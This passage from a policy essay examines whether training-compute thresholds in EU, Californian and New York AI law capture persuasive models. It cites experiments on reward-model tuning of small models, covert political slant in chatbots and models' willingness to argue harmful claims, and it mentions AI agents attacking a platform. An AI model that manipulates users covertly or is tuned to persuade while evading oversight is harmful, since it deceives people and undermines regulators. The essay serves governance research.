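This definition doesn't mention persuading voters. An influence operation could change the opinions of millions without killing anyone or destroying any property. Fraud comes closest, because the definition includes theft by false pretenses. A model that talked people out of their savings might qualify, but only if it acted without meaningful oversight and the losses from one incident passed $1 billion. SB 53's rules on reporting incidents also address deception, but only when a model deceives its own developer.

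New York's RAISE Act, which applies from January 2027, takes a similar approach, with the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations. It covers mass casualties or at least about $1 billion in damage, caused by weapons of mass destruction or by serious crimes by a model acting without human supervision. The covered harms do not include persuasion or manipulation of public opinion.

Premise 3 is therefore false for both states. A legislator who still thinks persuasion belongs in these laws would need to add it to the list of harms, because replacing compute with a better measure wouldn't change that list.

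In the EU, a narrower version of argument A still holds. Only developers of models above the threshold have to assess the risk of manipulation. Some models below the threshold can be as persuasive as some above it, so some persuasive models go unassessed. This argument depends only on the measured effects and where the threshold is set, not on what legislators intended.

### Five models against the thresholds

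The table compares five models from the persuasion experiments with the two thresholds. The compute figures for GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Grok-3 are outside estimates. Grok-3's persuasive effect comes from the third experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, and the other four effects come from the second.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | EU threshold (10²⁵) | California and New York (10²⁶) | Persuasive effect |
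|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.5 × 10²³ | 13 times below | 133 times below | 5.9 pp |
| Llama-3.1-8B with reward model | 7.5 × 10²³ | 13 times below | 133 times below | 9.0 pp |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 3.8 times above | 2.6 times below | 7.6 pp |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | about 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 3.8 times above | 2.6 times below | 8.6 pp |
| GPT-4.5 | about 2.1 × 10²⁶ | 21 times above | 2.1 times above | 11.4 pp |
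| Grok-3 | about 4.6 × 10²⁶ | 46 times above | 4.6 times above | 9.1 pp |

In at least one case, the EU threshold fails to separate more persuasive models from less persuasive ones. The tuned 8-billion-parameter Llama is below the threshold but at least as persuasive as both of the models just above it. The American threshold has a similar problem. Grok-3 is well above 10²⁶, yet it was less persuasive than the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, which is below the threshold by the main estimate.

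The pooled slope predicts that a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP would be only 1.6 points more persuasive than one trained with 10²⁵ FLOP. The two versions of GPT-4o differed by more than twice as much, at the same estimated training compute. A regulator who cared only about persuasion would have no good reason to prefer either figure as a threshold.

Outsiders can't always tell whether a model exceeds a compute threshold. The two estimates for GPT-4o fall on opposite sides of the American one. Regulators are better placed to tell because they can require the developer's own figures.

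GPT-4.5, the most persuasive model in its experiment, is above both thresholds. The EU threshold covers four of the five models in the table, including every one that moved opinion by more than 6 points without persuasion tuning. So it worked well for models that were persuasive when their developers released them, but it missed one that somebody else made persuasive afterwards.

### The threshold as a first filter

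Heim and Koessler argue that compute thresholds have two main functions. They help regulators see which models might cause large-scale harm, and they make companies put enough resources into understanding those risks. Heim and Koessler never proposed using compute to rank models, so the finding that it ranks persuaders badly is consistent with their account. In that account, developers above a threshold may have to take some precautions before their models are evaluated, but regulators should be able to lift these if the results are good.

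*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) similarly gives each type of threshold a different role. A compute threshold picks out models for scrutiny, a capability threshold concerns what a model can do, and a risk threshold concerns how much harm is likely. The paper treats them as complements that can't replace one another. On this view, a compute threshold doesn't need to measure persuasiveness, because a later evaluation should do that.

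This defence works well against the objection that thresholds burden harmless models, because if a model above the threshold turns out to be a poor persuader, its developer has to do little more than evaluate it. It works less well against the objection that thresholds miss dangerous models, because the threshold doesn't trigger an evaluation of models below it.

Heim and Koessler accept that some models trained with little compute could pose significant risks, and they expect other laws to address some of those risks. Regulators also have a practical reason to tolerate misses, since large models usually reach a new level of ability first and testing them gives early warning of what smaller models may do later. Erben and colleagues ask whether thresholds should give regulators this warning of "what is coming down the pipeline" or cover every model at a given level of capability. A fixed compute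 threshold can provide early warning fairly well, but to cover every such model it would have to keep falling as algorithms improve.

The persuasion results fit the early-warning purpose reasonably well. An evaluation of GPT-4o in the summer of 2024 could have shown an effect of 8 or 9 points, months before researchers got a small model to the same level. But it would have been informative only if someone had also asked how easily a smaller model could catch up, which can't be learned by testing the large model alone.

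Sara Hooker, then at the AI company Cohere, made the main case against compute thresholds in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argued that the relationship between compute and capability is increasingly unpredictable and that smaller models often outperform larger ones. She also found no clear scientific justification for setting a threshold at either 10²⁵ or 10²⁶, and warned that fixed numbers would soon go out of date. Heim and Koessler replied that her paper raised relevant problems but lacked nuance about the role thresholds can play and misdescribed the regulations that use them.

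Erben and colleagues answer each of her objections. They argue that the threshold need not correspond to a particular danger if its purpose is to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models, and that regular reviews can keep it current. They add that the Commission can designate small models that pose systemic risks without lowering the threshold for everyone.

Hooker has the stronger argument about whether compute predicts persuasiveness, as the tuned Llama and the two versions of GPT-4o show. Her critique is weaker against using thresholds to identify the most advanced models in general, since those still take an enormous amount of compute to train. The reply from Erben and colleagues is sound in principle, but it depends on the Commission using a power that is poorly suited to a small persuasive model used covertly. California and New York have no such power.

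Other indicators could supplement compute. *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, a study for the Commission's research service, proposes classifying models by both capability and safety tests. CADE's *EU researchers propose reach as a new measure of systemic risk* describes another study in the same series, which proposes counting a model's users. Adding a user count makes sense for persuasion, because a modest effect on a hundred million people matters more than a large effect on a thousand. But it would identify popular chatbots, and a covert operator has a strong incentive not to register as one.

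### Efficiency gains and compute spent at use

Compute thresholds also become less effective for every kind of risk as better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given ability. If that compute fell to a third each year, an ability that first appeared in a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP would be within reach of a model trained with 7.5 × 10²³ FLOP, the compute used for Llama-3.1-8B, about 2.4 years later. A fixed threshold would miss more models with that ability every year.

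A fixed threshold covers more models every year because developers keep increasing training compute. Erben and colleagues estimate that training compute for the largest models grows four- to five-fold a year. They judge that this growth still outpaces efficiency gains, though they stress how uncertain the measurements are. The growing number of covered models is a reason to raise the threshold, even though efficiency gains are a reason to lower it.

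They name one development that would defeat compute thresholds altogether. Developers could stop training larger base models and improve existing ones through cheap post-training, so that capabilities advanced while total compute barely changed. In 2025 they saw no sign of this happening to capabilities in general. For persuasion, however, the experiments had already produced a small-scale example. The reward model raised the effect of Llama-3.1-8B by 3.04 points. On the pooled slope, a developer would need about 80 times the training compute to get the same gain:

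10^(3.04 / 1.59) ≈ 82

The slope therefore predicts that an untuned model would need about 6 × 10²⁵ more FLOP, usefully spent, to be as persuasive as an 8-billion-parameter Llama with a reward model. That is six times the EU threshold. The slightly steeper slope from the ten identically tuned models gives about 3.4 × 10²⁵, which is still above the threshold.

Heim and Koessler discuss effective compute, which adjusts training compute for improvements of this kind. They consider it a better proxy for risk but much harder to measure. Persuasion adds a difficulty because the adjustment differs by skill. The reward model makes Llama-3.1-8B as good at changing opinions as a far larger model but does not improve its performance in biology or programming, so no single effective-compute figure would describe it.

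The other general problem is the compute used to run a model. A model can often do better by drafting several answers and choosing one, or by reasoning at length before it replies, and none of this counts as training. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, argued in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) that rapid growth in this use of compute would derail governance that relies on training thresholds. Erben and colleagues accept that small models could gain advanced capabilities this way. They leave this compute outside the threshold because the threshold applies to developers, and the people deploying a model usually decide how much of it to use.

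For persuasion, the amounts involved are surprisingly small. At two operations per parameter, an 8-billion-parameter model uses about 1.6 × 10¹⁰ FLOP to generate a token. With 12 drafts of 300 tokens in each of seven turns, a conversation takes:

12 × 300 × 7 × (1.6 × 10¹⁰) ≈ 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP

A million such conversations would take 4 × 10²⁰ FLOP, about 0.05% of the compute Meta used to train the model. Generating all 12 drafts takes about a quarter of the compute that the 405-billion-parameter Llama needs for one draft of the same length. These figures leave out the reward model, which probably used more compute than the model whose drafts it scored.

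Adding the compute used in running a model to the legal total would therefore not solve the problem. Even if the law counted every operation in a million conversations, the small Llama's total would be about one-thirteenth of the EU threshold. Ord's concern applies to tasks where performance depends on using a great deal of compute for each answer. In persuasion, a small amount of well-directed compute has a large effect, and counting operations cannot measure how well that compute is directed.

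### A threshold low enough for small models

To catch a persuasive 8-billion-parameter model, the threshold would have to be below 7.5 × 10²³ FLOP. A threshold just under that would still miss Qwen1.5-7B, which took about 1.7 × 10²³ FLOP to train and moved opinion by 5.4 points, nearly as much as the untuned Llama-3.1-8B. Including both models would require lowering the threshold to about 10²³ FLOP.

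That is the figure the Commission already uses to decide whether a model is general-purpose. The change would merge the two levels of the AI Act, placing the heaviest duties on nearly every developer of a general-purpose model. The compute to train a model like Llama-3.1-8B costs well under $1 million, which start-ups and some universities can afford. They would have to meet the same requirements as OpenAI and Google for evaluating and securing models and reporting incidents.

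Regulators would also struggle with the number of models. Erben and colleagues projected that between a few dozen and about 2,000 models would exceed 10²⁵ FLOP by August 2026, and they worried that the authorities couldn't assess that many in depth. A threshold a hundred times lower would cover many more.

Persuasion is especially expensive to test because it requires human participants. Telling similar models apart takes roughly 10,000 participants per group, so testing 1,000 models would require ten million people, even if all the models shared one control group. That is about 130 times the number who took part in the three experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues. A regulator could reduce the number needed by adjusting for participants' initial opinions, or by looking only for unusually persuasive models, but the testing would still be a huge undertaking.

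A more basic problem is that a lower threshold would require testing the wrong version of the model. Meta would evaluate Llama-3.1-8B as released, which has a persuasive effect of about 6 points. The extra 3 points appear only when someone else adds a reward model, possibly years later and in another country. The law could require Meta to test how persuasive others might make its model, which would be useful to know about an open-weight release. But whoever did the tuning would remain outside the rules unless the EU also dropped the one-third rule for modifications.

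A lower threshold would require more developers to document their models and report incidents, and would help regulators learn more about small models. But as a way to catch persuasive models trained with little compute, it would place the greatest burden on people who are not causing the problem.

### The EU threshold under review

In Europe, by contrast, the pressure has been to raise the threshold. Erben and colleagues recommended 10²⁶ FLOP because 10²⁵ would cover too many models, including older ones that probably posed no systemic risk. They also suggested reviewing the threshold twice a year. Their study doesn't represent the Commission's position.

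Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*, reported that France and Germany had also pushed for a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio was among the experts who supported a revision. The Commission planned to brief member states in September 2025. It can change the figure through a delegated act, which amends technical details of a law without reopening the whole text. Article 51 requires it to do so when necessary to keep up with the state of the art.

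LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reported that an internal list of the Commission's priorities for 2026 included the review of the compute threshold. The same list gave low priority to the criteria for designating models with systemic risk, according to Bertuzzi (2026), in *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation*. It was unclear whether the Commission would still adopt them during the year. Any delay would matter for persuasion, because designation is the only part of the EU system that could cover a small model.

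In April 2026, Bertuzzi reported that tens of models were likely to cross the threshold in the following months, and no update to it had been promised. The consolidated text of 27 July 2026 still sets it at 10²⁵, and the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments, did not change Article 51. On 2 August the Commission gained the power to enforce the rules. It can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before August 2025, which include all five in the table.

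Raising the threshold to 10²⁶ would remove the presumption of systemic risk from Llama-3.1-405B, and from GPT-4o if the lower estimate of its compute is right. Both can be highly persuasive with the right post-training, and Meta can't withdraw Llama because its parameters are public. The Commission could still keep such models in the systemic-risk category by designating them individually, but it would first need to decide what evidence of persuasiveness is enough.

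## Reasons why persuasion risk may still sit with large developers

The largest developers may still matter for persuasion risk despite weak scaling. Their models are very persuasive by human standards, they may have better tuning methods than anyone has published, and a very large number of people already talk to their chatbots. A law could also single them out by revenue or number of users instead of training compute.

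### Frontier models against expert persuaders

The slope of persuasion against compute shows how models compare with one another, not with people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments that tested frontier models against human persuaders, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 participants.

In the first three experiments, participants rated a British policy position from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with a person or a model, and rated the position again. The researchers didn't tell participants which they were talking to, and instructed the models to focus on facts and evidence. All the human persuaders except the randomly recruited workers competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters also chose the issues and had about eight hours of paid research time. The effects in the table are relative to a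 control group that chatted with a model about a non-political topic.

| Human persuaders | Their effect | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| 132 randomly recruited online workers | 4.7 pp | 8.2 pp |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 pp | 5.6 pp |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 pp | 5.9 pp |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 pp | 4.6 pp |

Every debater had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. Forty-three of them returned for eight hours of coaching, where they practised against the AI and saw what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. After the coaching, they still trailed the AI by 4.1 points.

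In the fourth experiment, participants talked with either Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children for seven years. They could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and Claude raised it by 21.3 pence, a difference of 14.7 pence per person.

The conditions favoured AI in some ways. All the conversations were in text between strangers, and the researchers disabled copying and pasting, so canvassers couldn't paste in prepared answers. But the effects were large, and a regulator could reasonably worry about them even if the next model is only slightly more persuasive.

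### Whether small models share the advantage

The researchers tested only frontier models, from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, so their results don't show that a small model would lose to the same people. In the earlier experiments, Llama-3.1-8B with a reward model moved opinion by 9.0 points, slightly more than the elite debaters did in this study. The comparison is rough because the issues, rating questions and control groups differed, but it gives no sign that the small model is much less persuasive than the debaters.

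The frontier models' advantage seems to come mostly from volume. The debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds to write, whereas the models' averaged 294 words and took under a second. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the models to roughly the debaters' length and speed, the number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12, and the models' lead over the coached debaters disappeared (0.0 points, 95% interval −1.7 to 1.6). Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims, on a logarithmic scale, accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect.

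A small model can also write long replies almost instantly, and knowing less might not make it much less persuasive. The number of accurate claims explained 75% of the variation in persuasion, less than the total number of claims did. Participants also barely noticed falsehoods. The share of false claims had a correlation of only 0.05 with their sense that the other side had lied or made things up.

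It is less certain that a small model could produce enough relevant claims. In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, instructions to use facts increased the number of claims most in the models that were most persuasive. The reward model added only about one claim per conversation for the two Llama models.

The number of claims can't fully explain persuasiveness either. Coaching raised the debaters from about 3 claims per conversation to about 4.6. The slowed-down AI made about 12 but was no more persuasive, so the debaters were more persuasive per claim. Participants also felt less understood by the slowed-down AI and enjoyed the conversation less. A small model that listed many facts but answered objections badly might therefore be less persuasive than we would expect from its number of claims.

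A direct test would compare Llama-3.1-8B, with and without a reward model, to a frontier model in the same experiment. In one version, the models would write freely. In another, they would be held to the same length and number of claims. About 1,000 conversations per model should be enough to detect a gap as large as the one between AI and the debaters, because comparisons with human groups of that size had margins of error of about 1.5 points. At 14 minutes each and the study's £12 an hour, paying participants for 1,000 conversations would cost about £2,800.

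Until someone runs that test, training compute is the best of the three triggers for this concern, because it identifies the most capable models before release, when they have no users or revenue. But if small models turn out to persuade as well as frontier ones, all three triggers would miss anyone who ran a small model privately.

### Private tuning methods and data

Hackenburg and colleagues argue that AI more persuasive than experts could concentrate influence among people who already have a lot of it. Large companies, political campaigns and governments could replace the professionals they now employ with the most persuasive systems, and beat rivals who have stronger arguments. They also consider the possibility that highly persuasive AI could help small charities and grassroots activists compete with well-funded opponents, if it became cheap and widely available.

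Weak scaling makes the second outcome more likely if small organisations can get equally good post-training. They may not be able to, because OpenAI has not disclosed the tuning that made the March 2025 version of GPT-4o so much more persuasive than its predecessor. Hackenburg and colleagues concluded from gains like this that powerful actors with privileged access to such post-training methods could have a substantial advantage in shaping public opinion.

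Access to data could add to this advantage. Reward models learn from conversations that researchers have good reasons to keep private. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that supported the comparison with experts, doesn't allow researchers to share transcripts with third parties, partly because people could use them to train persuasion models. This restriction makes misuse harder, but it also favours organisations that can afford to collect their own data.

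A large developer could run persuasion experiments routinely. It also has its users' conversations, but an ordinary chat seldom records what someone believed before and after it, so the developer would have to add survey questions or infer any change in belief from what people wrote later.

Large developers' advantage may not last, because the published reward-model method already helps weaker models catch up, and many organisations could afford it. But rivals probably couldn't copy a persuasive model just by training their own to imitate its conversations, since fine-tuning on persuasive examples did little to make the Llama models more persuasive.

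Outsiders can measure how persuasive a released model is, but they can't easily find out whether its developer keeps a more persuasive version for itself or for selected customers. A compute threshold wouldn't reveal this either, because the two versions could have almost the same training compute.

Revenue is a better trigger than compute, since it reflects a company's ability to pay for experiments and specialist staff. But California's $500 million revenue threshold is more than 2,000 times the estimated cost of collecting the data for a reward model. It would cover the companies with the most resources but not a political consultancy that had built a good reward model.

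### The chatbot as a channel

The company that supplies a persuasive model has a kind of influence that a campaign renting it lacks, because the company decides which positions the model will argue for. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that this influence would remain even if every user had equal access. For example, two parties could pay for the same model but get unequal help from it if it argued for one party's tax plan without reservation but added caveats to the other's.

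A supplier also has its own audience, the people who use its chatbot. Weak scaling makes this audience more important, because if large and small models persuade about equally well, their influence depends mainly on how many people talk to them.

The largest measured effects come from chatbots instructed to persuade. Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025) describes experiments in which a chatbot moved supporters of Donald Trump almost 4 points towards Kamala Harris on a 100-point scale before the 2024 US election. In Canada and Poland, opposition supporters shifted by up to 10 points.

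Ordinary conversations can also change political views. Yale University's *AI's hidden bias* (2026) reports that chatbots' summaries of historical events influenced people's social and political opinions, although nobody had asked the chatbots to persuade. Other experiments biased the chatbot without telling its users. PsyPost's *Just a few chats with a biased AI* describes one at the University of Washington, in which researchers added hidden instructions to each message, such as to respond as a radical left-wing Democrat. The participants were 150 Republicans and 149 Democrats, according to GeekWire's *AI chatbots sway political opinions but education could offer protection*. The conversations significantly influenced their opinions on obscure topics such as covenant marriage, which is harder to end than ordinary marriage. The researchers chose such topics because few people have firm views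 on them, so the effects on more familiar issues may be smaller.

Warning people that an AI is biased doesn't necessarily stop it from influencing them. UNN's *AI can influence public opinion even if its bias is known* reports on an experiment in which about 2,500 people used a biased AI assistant to write about issues such as the death penalty and fracking. Their views moved towards the assistant's side, even when the researchers had warned them of the bias. The shift was larger than when people read similar suggestions as fixed text.

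A supplier could produce this kind of tilt with one line of instructions and no extra training compute, though the experiments don't show that any supplier has done so. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, examined real accounts. In the last days before the US midterm elections of November 2026, 160 people in five states asked ChatGPT the same political questions from their own accounts, with its memory of earlier conversations switched on and off. Two other AI models rated the slant of the answers.

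With memory on, ChatGPT's answers moved towards the user's own party by 0.10 standard deviations, or roughly a tenth of a point on a seven-point scale. When asked for voting advice, it gave an outright recommendation in only 2 of 576 answers. These results are preliminary, and the researchers did not measure whether the answers changed users' opinions. A slant towards each user's own party would tend to reinforce existing views, whereas a supplier with a political aim would want to push everyone the same way.

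Small effects can add up across a large audience. The Center for Information Technology Policy cites surveys in which between 8% and 40% of US adults had used AI for election information. The lower figure is about 20 million people. Suppose, hypothetically, that a slanted chatbot moved each of them by half a point. A campaign whose bot moved people by 10 points would need a million conversations to match the total shift.

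Open bias could drive away a developer's users and attract regulators. It might also fail to persuade some people. In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025), an experiment with 336 participants, people with moderate views seemed easiest to convince, while those with more extreme views sometimes became more entrenched. A subtle slant is less likely to provoke this reaction and is harder to detect.

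The number of users is the best trigger for this concern, and the EU's Digital Services Act already uses it. The act places its strictest duties on online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT under these rules, making it the first AI chatbot to fall under the act (Schumacher, 2026, *EU puts ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under stricter rules*). OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with duties to assess and reduce systemic risks, including risks to elections (Business Standard, *EU classifies ChatGPT as 'Very Large Online Search Engine' under DSA*).

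The designation may not cover everything that matters for persuasion. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, note that the figure of 159.1 million European users is for ChatGPT's search function, and many conversations don't involve a web search. They argue that OpenAI may have to assess the chat function too, as a system related to the search engine, but the question is still open. A count of ChatGPT's users would also leave out people who use OpenAI's models through another company's app. Revenue would be a weaker trigger than user numbers, because a free chatbot can reach many people while earning little.

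### Opinion and action

The scaling experiments measured opinions, but someone trying to win an election or raise money needs people to act. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) instructed frontier models to get people to sign real petitions on causes such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. The two experiments involved 14,779 British adults, who counted as having signed only if they entered their name and email address on a separate website and agreed to receive updates. Talking with a model raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

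Changing opinions and prompting action seemed to require different things. Of eight strategies in the second experiment, giving facts about the issue was among the best at changing opinions and the worst at getting petition signatures. It raised signing by 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 when the model could combine all the strategies. Opinions changed mostly among people who did not already support the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who did.

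Hackenburg and colleagues also found no significant correlation between a condition's effect on support for the petition and its effect on signing (0.05 across 15 conditions in the first experiment and 0.18 across eight in the second). With so few conditions, the 95% intervals are wide, roughly −0.5 to 0.5 and −0.6 to 0.8, so a fairly strong positive relationship is still possible. The poor result for factual arguments is firmer evidence because it comes from directly comparing large, randomly assigned groups.

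As training compute grows, models' ability to persuade people to act could therefore rise faster or slower than their ability to change opinions. It might rise faster if larger models are better at getting someone to commit to a plan over several turns. But the eight strategies differed by only 7.5 points, and results were broadly similar across the models, which suggests that skill may matter little once someone has agreed to talk. The researchers suspect that getting people to engage is the main obstacle. Testing the ten identically tuned open-weight models on the petition task would show whether scale affects persuasion to act.

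Without such a test, there is no measured basis for using training compute as the trigger for rules on persuasion. If engagement is the main obstacle, the number of people reached matters more than compute, but a chatbot's user count may be the wrong measure. The people most likely to act are existing sympathisers, and a campaign or charity can contact them directly. Political campaigns already send billions of text messages each election cycle, according to Hackenburg and colleagues. A rule aimed at this kind of persuasion would need to be based on the number of people a campaign contacts with AI, whatever the size of the model or its developer.

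## Tracking persuasion as a dangerous capability

Several AI companies test new models for abilities that could cause severe harm, and decide in advance what they will do if a model has them. This practice, called dangerous-capability tracking, needs a named capability, a level at which extra safeguards apply, and a test of whether a model has reached that level. Because it tests what a model can do, it could in principle identify persuasive models that compute thresholds miss.

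OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) applies this method to biological and chemical weapons. A model reaches the "High" level if it gives people with only basic training meaningful help in creating a known threat, beyond what they could have managed with the tools of 2021. OpenAI tests for this with questions about five stages of making a biological weapon, from the first idea to the weapon's release. OpenAI must have safeguards against misuse in place before it deploys a model that reaches this level.

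### Why persuasion fits badly

A capability level for biological weapons can refer to something definite, because a weapon either works or doesn't, even if models become helpful gradually. Persuasion has no similar event that could define a level. The pooled slope implies that growing compute adds about 1.1 percentage points a year to the persuasive effect of frontier models, and there is no reason to treat an 11-point effect as dangerous if a 10-point effect was safe.

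The top level for persuasion in OpenAI's first framework, as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, was the ability to "convince almost anyone to take action on a belief" against their own interests. That is so far beyond an average shift of 10 points that a model could become much more persuasive without coming near it. But if the level were lowered to, say, being more persuasive than a professional canvasser, frontier models would already have passed it in text conversations.

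Tests of persuasion also need thousands of human participants. OpenAI now releases models more often, so its framework relies on automated tests, which can't directly measure a change in human opinion.

Finally, testing the released model can understate what someone else could get it to do. OpenAI treats any single test result as a lower bound for every capability. For a closer estimate, it tests versions of its models that rarely refuse, and recommends fine-tuning them if it plans to release the parameters. Tests can understate persuasion by a large amount, since a reward model made the small Llama 51% more persuasive.

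Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, criticised the 2025 framework for no longer requiring safety tests of fine-tuned models, according to Fortune (2025). Under the framework, a model fine-tuned from one below the High level ordinarily needs no extra safeguards unless OpenAI has reason to suspect a significant increase in capability. This default would have been wrong for the small Llama, but it is easier to defend for models that already have extensive post-training, because they gained much less from the reward model.

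### OpenAI's removal of persuasion

The original version of OpenAI's framework included persuasion as a category, and OpenAI planned to rate each model's risk both before and after adding safeguards. It dropped the category in April 2025. The new version covers only severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI also argued that many persuasion risks need solutions across society, such as ways of showing where content came from.

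According to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company now handles persuasion by other means: the Model Spec (a public document on how its models should behave), restrictions on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse, including influence operations.

OpenAI tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and either instantaneous or irremediable. OpenAI didn't explain which criterion persuasion fails, but severity is the most obvious candidate. No experiment connects a 10-point shift in opinion with thousands of deaths, although a manipulated election could conceivably lead to a war. It is also doubtful that the harm is irremediable, because more than half of the measured shift fades within a month and opponents can respond, but an election result stands even if opinion later shifts back.

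Persuasion does better on the other criteria. Researchers can measure it, though doing so is expensive. A harm counts as net new if nobody could have caused it in 2021 at the same scale or cost without frontier AI. Propagandists could hire people to argue online in 2021, but they couldn't hold a million individual conversations cheaply. The case for no longer tracking persuasion therefore rests mainly on OpenAI's high bar for harm, and it could hold even if models are persuasive.

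Mowshowitz found OpenAI's reasoning unconvincing. He agreed that many aspects of persuasion need a response from society but denied that this excuses the company. He reported that o3, one of OpenAI's models, recommended bringing persuasion back, at least as a research category. OpenAI uses that label for capabilities that may become dangerous but don't yet meet its criteria. It commits to improving the tests for them and publishing summaries where feasible.

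A research category would suit persuasion well because it is meant for cases like this, where the link between changed opinions and severe harm is poorly understood. It would also not require a fixed danger level.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) promised another revision of the framework in August 2026 because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and a coming model showed signs of dangerous hacking abilities. The planned changes concern monitoring, alignment and security, with no mention of persuasion.

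OpenAI revised the Model Spec in October 2026. According to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, human agency is now one of its five core values, and models should help users make their own decisions. OpenAI acknowledged that its current models don't fully follow the new version. Such a rule can discourage manipulation, but it doesn't measure how persuasive a model is.

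### Google DeepMind and Anthropic

Google DeepMind, by contrast, added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. A model reaches the framework's threshold if someone could misuse it to systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, and this could reasonably be expected to cause severe harm. The framework doesn't quantify "substantially", so the company has to judge when a gradual increase in this ability is large enough to count.

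Anthropic's voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy sets thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research (Anthropic, 2026), but not for persuasion. The company's Frontier Compliance Framework, published in December 2025, does cover harmful manipulation and sorts capabilities into tiers.

Anthropic says the second document is how it complies with California's SB 53 and other regulations. SB 53 doesn't include persuasion among its catastrophic risks, so the document most likely covers manipulation because of EU rules rather than Anthropic's own priorities.

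### Harmful manipulation in the EU Code of Practice

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the Code defines harmful manipulation as the strategic distortion of the behaviour or beliefs of large populations or high-stakes decision-makers through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting. The definition gives particular weight to long conversations and to influence that people can't reasonably detect. A model that wins an open debate is therefore less of a concern than one that covertly influences millions of voters, even if both change opinion by the same amount.

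Companies that sign the Code must always treat harmful manipulation as a systemic risk, along with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, as the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) sets out. For each of these risks, they have to:

- write scenarios of how the harm could come about
- evaluate the model, including with open-ended tests that look for unexpected behaviour
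- set risk tiers and describe the safeguards required at each
- estimate when they will have a model above the highest tier they have reached so far
- complete a full assessment before putting the model on the market, and keep monitoring it afterwards

Signatories set their own tiers, so two companies could get the same result from the same experiment and reach different conclusions about whether they need more safeguards.

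The Code deals better with persuasion post-training. Signatories should consider, as far as they can reasonably foresee, the software others may build around a model and the computing resources available when it is in use. Selecting replies with a reward model requires both, and developers should be able to foresee this use because researchers have published the method. When evaluating a model, signatories must also draw out its abilities at least as well as the people likely to misuse it could.

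Weak scaling creates a legal difficulty under the AI Act, which requires a systemic risk to be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. The independent experts who chaired the drafting of the chapter urged the Commission to enforce the duties only for risks "specific to the frontier of capabilities". If a small tuned model persuades about as well as a frontier model, a developer could argue that persuasion isn't a systemic risk. That argument is reasonable for short political conversations. It is weaker for an AI agent that manages thousands of targets over weeks, because that task may require abilities that small models lack.

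Monitoring how people use models could reveal harm that experiments miss. At a meeting with signatories in July 2026, the Commission's AI Office discussed using such data to complement pre-release tests, according to CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*. For persuasion, the data could include how often users ask a model to write political messages in bulk. A company could monitor its own service this way, but not copies of an open-weight model running elsewhere.

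### Willingness to persuade

How well a model persuades is a different question from whether it will try. *Emergent Persuasion* (Chang, Ho and colleagues, 2025) calls the first "persuasive success", meaning a measurable change in someone's belief, and the second a "persuasion attempt". The scaling experiments measured success using models instructed to argue for ordinary political positions, a task they seldom have reason to refuse.

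The Attempt to Persuade Evaluation (APE), which the research organisation FAR.AI released in August 2025, measures whether models are willing to attempt persuasion. It has 600 claims in six categories, from harmless opinions to conspiracy theories and plainly harmful acts such as joining a terrorist group. For each claim, the model is told to persuade a simulated user who doubts it, and an evaluator judges whether the reply tries to. No human participant sees the arguments, so researchers can cover topics that would be unethical to test on people.

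In the first round of tests, even the most cautious model attempted persuasion on about a quarter of the plainly harmful claims. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) then tested three newer models. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 attempted persuasion on fewer than 10% of these claims. Google's Gemini 3 Pro did so on nearly all of them, compared with 35% for the older Gemini 2.5 Pro.

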